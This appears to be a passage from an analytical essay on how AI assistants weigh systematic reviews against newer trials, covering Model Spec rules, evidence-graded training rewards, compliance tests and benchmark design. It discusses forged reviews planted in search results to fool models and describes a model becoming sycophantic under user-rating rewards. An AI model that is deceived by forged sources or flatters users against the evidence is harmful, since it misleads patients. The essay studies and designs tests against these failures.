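Whether this training helps depends on how often the outside source is right. If it is right half of the time, overall accuracy rises from 54% to 71%. But if it is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls from 92% to 88%:

0.95 × 96.7 + 0.05 × 10.7 = 92.4

0.95 × 89.6 + 0.05 × 51.7 = 87.7

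The break-even point is a source accuracy of about 85%. Making a model more sceptical of everything could therefore improve its answers to users with mistaken beliefs but worsen its use of good reviews. The questions were not about medical evidence, so the figures will differ, but the same trade-off could arise whenever developers train a model to resist outside claims.

### When the label is false

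Models appraise evidence poorly, which is a reason for them to defer to reviews. But a model that defers to anything labelled as a review is easy to deceive. A user could paste in an invented abstract under Cochrane's name, or a company could call its marketing document a systematic review. Repeating the document on several websites would make the model more likely to accept it.

A model may not notice that the content is false either. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested models on the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses. Every model worked factually incorrect evidence into a coherent but false conclusion instead of rejecting it. Even when given the right studies, the best model scored only 3.17 out of 5.

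Forgeries would have to be common before following labels became worse than judging everything alone. Suppose that genuine reviews are right 90% of the time, that forged ones are never right, and that an assistant judging for itself is right 65% of the time. Following the label gives more correct answers until the share of forgeries reaches

1 − 0.65 / 0.90 = 28%

The real share is probably far lower for most questions, but it could be much higher for a disputed drug or for documents that users paste into a conversation, because forgers choose their targets.

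An assistant can check where a review came from much more easily than it can appraise 25 trials. It can look for the review in the Cochrane Library, compare the published conclusion with the one it was given, and see whether a newer version exists. If it cannot find the review, it can treat the document as an unverified claim, however official it looks. This check would catch an invented review or an altered conclusion, but not a genuine review that includes fabricated trials.

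## How a rule could be written, trained and tested

OpenAI already has a written rule about evidence in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version tells models to answer factual questions from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support" (OpenAI, 2025). When people hold several views, models should describe the significant ones and give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

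Supporters of all three views could accept this wording, because it leaves open which source has the strongest support when a review and a trial disagree. The most widely accepted view can also differ from the one the evidence best supports. In January 2026, for example, guidelines on beta-blockers still did not reflect the newest meta-analysis. OpenAI did not explain how a model should combine acceptance and evidence. Its example of a factual question is whether the Earth is flat, on which the two agree.

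Another default in the Model Spec is hard to reconcile with the strictest kind of deference. OpenAI counts it as lying if a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. An assistant that left out a large new trial because its results conflicted with a review would probably break that rule. It could still defer to the review in what it believes or advises, as long as it mentioned the trial.

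A developer also has to decide who may switch the rule off. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and it lets users and the businesses that build on its models explicitly override the default of objectivity. In one of its examples, a business tells the model to speak as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so. A company selling turmeric might similarly tell the model to argue that turmeric relieves knee pain, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. Giving the rule a higher rank would protect that company's customers, but it could also stop a debating tool from arguing the weaker side. As a compromise, the developer could let businesses choose which side the assistant argues, but not what it says a review found.

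On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. It kept the default of approaching questions objectively, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from a guess about what they would like to hear. This matters more now that OpenAI tells models to use memories of past conversations. If stored memories show that a user distrusts drug companies, the assistant should not lean towards whichever trial makes a drug look useless.

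Mowshowitz's main new criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) was that many of the examples added to the spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The flat-Earth example has the same weakness. To teach a model about conflicting evidence, a developer would need examples in which a good review and a good trial disagree.

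### Wikipedia's rule for medical sources

Wikipedia's editors have worked with a more detailed rule for years. Under their guideline, *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)*, editors should base medical statements on reviews, especially systematic ones, and on the guidelines of major medical bodies. Editors should generally avoid citing single studies, and should not use one to contradict a review.

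Under the guideline, editors should also look for reviews from the last five years or so, and preferably from the last two or three, but can relax this in fields where little new research appears. They should not automatically prefer the newest review. The five-year limit is close to what Shojania's team found, which was that important new evidence overtook a review after a median of 5.5 years.

Wikipedia's editors are often anonymous, and nobody can check their expertise. Under the guideline, they therefore should not reject a high-quality type of source because they personally object to its inclusion criteria, funding or conclusions. This leaves little room for the selective fault-finding a sycophantic assistant might do, but it also stops an editor from acting on a real fault.

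An assistant could not simply copy Wikipedia's rule, because a patient with a prescription has to decide today and cannot wait for the next review the way an encyclopaedia can. An assistant may also know the user's age and illnesses, whereas Wikipedia's editors write one article for everybody.

### Three sample rules

A rule for default deference might read:

> When sources disagree on a factual question, find the most recent evidence synthesis that covers the question and whose authors fixed their methods in advance. Give its conclusion and certainty rating as your answer. Mention any later study that disagrees, but do not let it change the answer.

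For case-by-case weighing, a developer could write:

> When sources disagree, look for all the relevant evidence, including evidence the user has not shown you. Judge each source by its methods, size, date and independence, and by how closely the people in it resemble the user. Give the conclusion that the evidence as a whole best supports, and explain what decided it. Check that you would judge each study the same way if its result were reversed.

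And for conditional deference:

> Follow the most recent sound synthesis unless one of the listed exceptions applies. A persuasive argument is not an exception. If an exception applies, name it, say how much it changes the answer, and give the fact that triggered it, such as the date of the reviewers' last search.

Small differences in a rule's wording can change which evidence an assistant uses. If the developer had written "Cochrane review" instead of "evidence synthesis" in the first rule, an assistant would still quote the 2021 review of beta-blockers and ignore the newer meta-analysis.

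To show how the rules differ, the table gives each rule's answer to the heart-attack patient's question at two dates. By September 2025, REBOOT and the Norwegian and Danish trials had come out, but the meta-analysis that combined them had not.

| Rule | September 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default deference | The drug probably reduces the risk of death, though a new trial disagrees | No clear benefit if the ejection fraction is 50% or more |
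| Case-by-case weighing | Unclear, because the old trials may not apply to patients today and the new ones disagree | Probably little benefit at 50% or more |
| Conditional deference | The review's conclusion is in doubt, because large new trials have appeared since its search | No clear benefit at 50% or more, with an explanation of why an older review differs |

All three rules now lead to nearly the same answer. They differed mainly during the about ten weeks between the trials in late August 2025 and the meta-analysis in November. On a question where nobody pools the new trials, the rules could give different answers for years.

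### Rewarding a model for finding good evidence

A model can recite a rule without following it. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) built an evidence hierarchy into such a score in *Med-R3*.

They trained small models on 10,521 medical questions, with 16 attempts at each. The models could search a collection of about 600,000 papers, 470,000 Wikipedia entries, 10,000 books and 10,000 guidelines, and each search returned five documents. Training had three stages:

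1. The model learned to reason through questions and earned credit for searching at least three times.
2. It earned credit for the quality of the documents it found and for how much it used them.
3. It earned credit only for correct answers in the right format.

To measure quality in the second stage, another model, DeepSeek-V3, gave each document an evidence level *e* from 1 (most credible) to 6. The score for an attempt that retrieved D documents was

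R = (1/D) × Σ(6 − (eⱼ − 1))

A document at level 1 thus earns 6 points and one at level 6 earns 1 point. If a search returns documents at levels 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, the score is

(6 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 1) / 5 = 4.2

Lu and colleagues rescaled this score before adding it to the others.

The formula ignores a document's date and whether it answers the question, so five outdated meta-analyses would get the maximum score of 6.0. If a model had found five old meta-analyses on beta-blockers and a better search replaced one with REBOOT, a randomised trial that would probably be at level 2, the score would fall to 5.8. The model would lose points for finding the one document that might change the answer, unless the trial also helped it to answer correctly.

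A developer could fix this by multiplying each document's points by its relevance rⱼ, from 0 to 1, and its currency cⱼ:

R = (1/D) × Σ rⱼcⱼ(7 − eⱼ)

Suppose cⱼ is 1 for a current document and 0.5 for a review that newer evidence has overtaken, and all the documents are relevant. The five old meta-analyses now score 3.0. Replacing one with REBOOT raises the score to

(4 × 3 + 5) / 5 = 3.4

The 0.5 figure is arbitrary. The grader would also have to recognise which reviews are out of date, which is harder than recognising a meta-analysis, because a meta-analysis is usually labelled as one in its title.

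Lu and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, without the quality score to see how much the score helped. Average accuracy across their medical tests fell from 56.0% to 54.2%. Removing the credit for using retrieved material lowered accuracy slightly more, to 53.7%. Searching for better kinds of evidence seems to have helped a little, but the gain is small enough that a second training run could give a noticeably different figure.

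### What exam questions cannot show

Most of these tests consisted of exam questions, and exam boards generally avoid topics that experts still dispute. A model can answer these exam questions by finding any source that states the accepted view. Its average accuracy would hardly change even if it handled every real conflict in the evidence badly.

The training questions had the same limitation. Lu and colleagues removed questions without a single right answer and questions that a strong model failed on all 16 attempts. This is sensible when grading is automatic, but it probably also removed most questions on which a review and a new trial disagreed, so the model had little chance to learn when to depart from a review's conclusion.

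Exam questions are also undated, so if the expected answer comes from a review that has since become outdated, a model loses a mark for basing its answer on the newer trial. Exams also never test whether a candidate will change an answer to please the person asking.

### Filtering evidence before the model reads it

A developer can also build a preference for good evidence into the search tool without changing the model. *META-RAG* (2025) describes a system that ranks medical papers before passing them to a model. It scores each paper for its publication type and date, so that a recent meta-analysis ranks above an old case report. It then compares the papers' findings and drops papers whose findings are outliers, unless it rates those papers as reliable.

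The magnesium trials show why that exception is necessary. A filter that removed every outlier would have removed ISIS-4, whose result was correct. The exception would keep ISIS-4 because the trial was large and randomised, but it might not have kept Marshall and Warren's small study of ulcers in 1984.

Filtering also keeps papers from the user, because a model's answer cannot include a paper the model never received. It would be safer to move outlying studies down the list and label them than to delete them.

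*Med-R2* (2025), an earlier project by some of the same researchers as *Med-R3*, took an intermediate approach. It guided a model through the steps that evidence-based medicine teaches doctors, including framing the question, finding evidence, appraising it and applying it to the patient.

Commercial developers now filter evidence too. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering businesses versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Whoever selects the contents of such an index determines which sources the assistant can defer to. If the index held reviews but few new trials, the assistant would behave much as if it deferred to reviews by default, whatever its written rule.

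### When training pulls against the rule

Other training rewards can undo a rule. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' written rules, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In October 2026 OpenAI was still adjusting GPT-6 to make it less flattering.

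Invented numbers show how this could affect a rule about evidence. Suppose an answer that follows the rule earns 1 point from a grader, and one that breaks it earns none. Users who arrive with a favourite study approve of 40% of the answers that follow the rule and 90% of those that simply agree with them. If each approval is worth *w* points, the model earns more by agreeing whenever

0.9w > 1 + 0.4w

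which means whenever *w* is more than 2. The developer would have changed nothing in the written rule, and a tester who read only the rule would not see the problem.

Default and conditional deference are easier to reward than case-by-case weighing, for the same reasons they are easier to check. To reward good weighing, a grader has to know which source was right, and that may take years to find out. LeLorier and colleagues compared meta-analyses with later large trials for only 40 outcomes, which is far too few to train a model.

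### Testing whether a model follows its rule

OpenAI's compliance test shows that a developer can measure whether a model follows a rule without knowing who is right. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. A grader model reads the Spec, the response and a short note on what would count as compliance, then scores the response from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the response passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

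The test has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, so it provides little evidence about any one rule. A model that broke a rule 63% of the time would still pass three conversations in a row about once in 20 attempts. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that they used few prompts for a document of this scope. They also used simple everyday situations rather than attempts to trick the model.

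The same method would work for parts of a rule about evidence if a tester wrote a few hundred conversations for it. A grader can check whether the assistant reported the certainty rating, mentioned the new trial, or named a genuine exception. Guo and Wolfe also tested their grading notes on invented responses that people had already labelled as compliant or not. The same check would help catch a note that rewards the wrong behaviour.

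Compliance is still different from accuracy. An assistant could have followed any of the three sample rules perfectly in 1993 and recommended magnesium.

### Why agreement with reviewers is a poor score

Most existing datasets measure accuracy by agreement with a trusted source. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), by Google researchers, explicitly measures a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers on uncertain or controversial matters, using claims that fact-checkers had judged. Google's smallest PaLM 2 model scored near chance, and the largest scored about 80%.

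*MedREQAL* (2024) applied a similar idea to medicine. It turned the conclusions of Cochrane reviews into questions, and a model had to classify the evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or being insufficient. MedEvidence also uses Cochrane's conclusions as the answers.

An assistant that copied the reviewers every time would get full marks on such tests, even on questions that the reviewers had got wrong.

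Some newer datasets come closer:

- *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) includes 512 questions on which the conclusions of reviews changed over time, but it always treats the newer review as correct.
- *HealthContradict* (2025) gives a model two documents that contradict each other on a health question, along with an answer that experts have verified. The documents are not a review and a later study that challenges it.
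- *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests models only on guidelines that did change, so a model never has to recognise weak new evidence that should change nothing.

The last limitation matters for measuring wrong switches, because a model that accepted every new claim would do well on a test made up entirely of real changes.

### A test with conflicts frozen in the past

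A better test would use real conflicts that later evidence has settled. Researchers would choose a cutoff date, such as 1 January 2019, and list every review current then whose conclusion a large trial later tested. They would then search for studies and expert arguments from before the cutoff that disagreed with each review. The assistant would see only documents from before the cutoff and would have to say which side was more likely to be right.

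The researchers should include every conflict that meets their criteria. If they picked the examples themselves, they would probably remember Marshall and forget Rosenow, who blamed ulcers on infected teeth. They should also decide in advance how a later trial settles a conflict. They might count the dissenter as right if the trial's confidence interval includes the dissenter's estimate but not the review's, and the review as right in the opposite case. If the interval includes both or neither, the conflict is unsettled, and the researchers should report how many such cases they left out.

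For magnesium, the review's estimate was a 50% reduction in deaths, while a sceptic would have predicted no change. The interval in ISIS-4 ran from no change to 12% higher odds of death, so the sceptic would have been right.

Later trials are better judges than later reviews, because an updated review often has the same authors as the original. They still make mistakes. Suppose the trial gives the wrong verdict in 10% of cases, independently of what the assistant says. An assistant that is really right 80% of the time would then appear to be right in

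0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of cases, and an assistant that is right 90% of the time would score 82%. The test would still rank them correctly, but their real difference of 10 points would look like 8.

Funders also tend to pay for large trials when they already doubt the existing evidence, so dissenters will probably be right more often in this test than in ordinary conversations.

### Labels, forgeries and controls

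Testing an assistant on frozen conflicts would show how often it is right, but not why. Researchers could investigate the reasons by changing one feature of a conflict at a time.

Testers could show the assistant the same abstract under Cochrane's name, a drug company's and an unknown blogger's. Some difference in its answers would be reasonable, since Cochrane's rules on conflicts of interest make its reviews more trustworthy than most. But if the assistant also had the full methods and data, the name should matter much less. If its answer still depended mainly on the name, someone could easily fool it by putting a false name on the abstract.

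Researchers could test that directly by planting fake reviews among the search results, some crude and some with a plausible registration number, and seeing whether the assistant checks that the reviews exist. They should keep the fake reviews inside a simulated search engine to avoid misleading real users, as the papers on the invented eye condition did.

Another group of cases would pair an old review with a large trial published after the review's last search. Half of the trials should contradict the review and half should confirm it, because otherwise an assistant could succeed by always choosing the newer document. The researchers should also include small, badly run newer trials that contradict sound reviews, to detect assistants that follow the date instead of the evidence.

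Finally, the test needs control questions on which the sources don't conflict. If every source agrees that a treatment works and the assistant still describes a scientific dispute, it has learned to invent disagreement. In some controls, the sources should only appear to conflict, as when one reports "no good evidence" of harm and another warns of possible harm.

Each conflict should appear in at least two versions, one from a user who hopes the review is right and one from a user who hopes it is wrong. The evidence is the same in every version, so any difference in the assistant's conclusion would be sycophancy.

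### Counting the errors

The two main measures are

missed-dissent rate = missed dissents / conflicts in which the dissenter was right

wrong-switch rate = wrong switches / conflicts in which the synthesis was right

A missed dissent occurs when the assistant stays with a synthesis that was wrong. An assistant that always defers has a missed-dissent rate of 100% and a wrong-switch rate of zero.

An assistant could avoid both errors by always answering that the evidence is unclear, so the researchers should also ask it for probabilities and check its calibration. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely will be true.

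The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If *p* is the probability the assistant gave and *y* is 1 when the claim was true and 0 when it was false, the penalty is

(p − y)²

Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true. An assistant that gives 70% can expect a penalty of

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

The expected penalty rises to 0.30 if the assistant exaggerates its confidence to 100%, and to 0.25 if it retreats to 50%. A developer could also use the Brier score as a reward in training, as long as the assistant was then tested on different conflicts.

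Simple deference is a demanding baseline. If dissenters are right in 5% of conflicts, an assistant that always gives the review a 95% chance of being right has an average penalty of only 0.0475. An assistant that weighs each case individually would need a lower average penalty to justify the effort.

The test would also need many conflicts, because dissenters are rarely right. To measure a missed-dissent rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points, the researchers would need about 81 conflicts in which the dissenter was right. If that happens in 5% of conflicts, they would have to assemble about 1,600. They could assemble fewer by deliberately including more successful dissenters, but they would then have to correct the results for that selection.

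Suppose they make dissenters right in half of the test cases, and an assistant has a missed-dissent rate of 30% and a wrong-switch rate of 5%. It makes errors in 17.5% of the test cases, compared with 50% for an assistant that always defers. But where dissenters are right in only 5% of conflicts, its error rate is

0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 6.25%

which is worse than the 5% from always deferring. A headline score from the unadjusted test would favour the wrong policy.

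### When the model remembers the answer

Current models were trained on text about ISIS-4. If a researcher shows one the evidence on magnesium from 1993 and asks what to believe, it may reject the drug because its training data included the 1995 result. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model is excellent at judging dissenters.

Researchers can check whether the model has memorised the outcome by asking the same question without the documents. If the model still answers correctly, they should analyse that case separately. A wrong answer would not rule out memorisation, because the documents might trigger recall.

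They could also disguise the case by renaming the drug and altering the dates. This removes some clues, but also some knowledge that a good judge would use. For example, a model that doesn't know the drug is magnesium can't consider what magnesium does to heart muscle. The model may also still recognize the case if the trial results are distinctive.

Conflicts settled after a model's training ended avoid the problem, as long as the model cannot search the web for the result. There are few of these for any new model, and they cannot be used to test later models that have trained on the outcome.

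The most convincing test would have an assistant predict the results of unfinished trials, because nobody could know those results yet and the model could not have been trained on them. Trial registers list large trials that are under way and their expected completion dates. Researchers could choose trials that test the conclusion of an existing review, give an assistant each of the three sample rules in turn, and publish its predictions before the results come out.

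The main drawback is the wait for trial results. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 and, according to Releasebot, plans to retire it from ordinary chats on 23 December. Many trials will therefore report only after the models that predicted their results have gone out of use. Researchers could shorten the wait by choosing trials due to report within a few months. They could also give the same rules to several models, because a rule that does best with all of them is more likely to do best with their successors.
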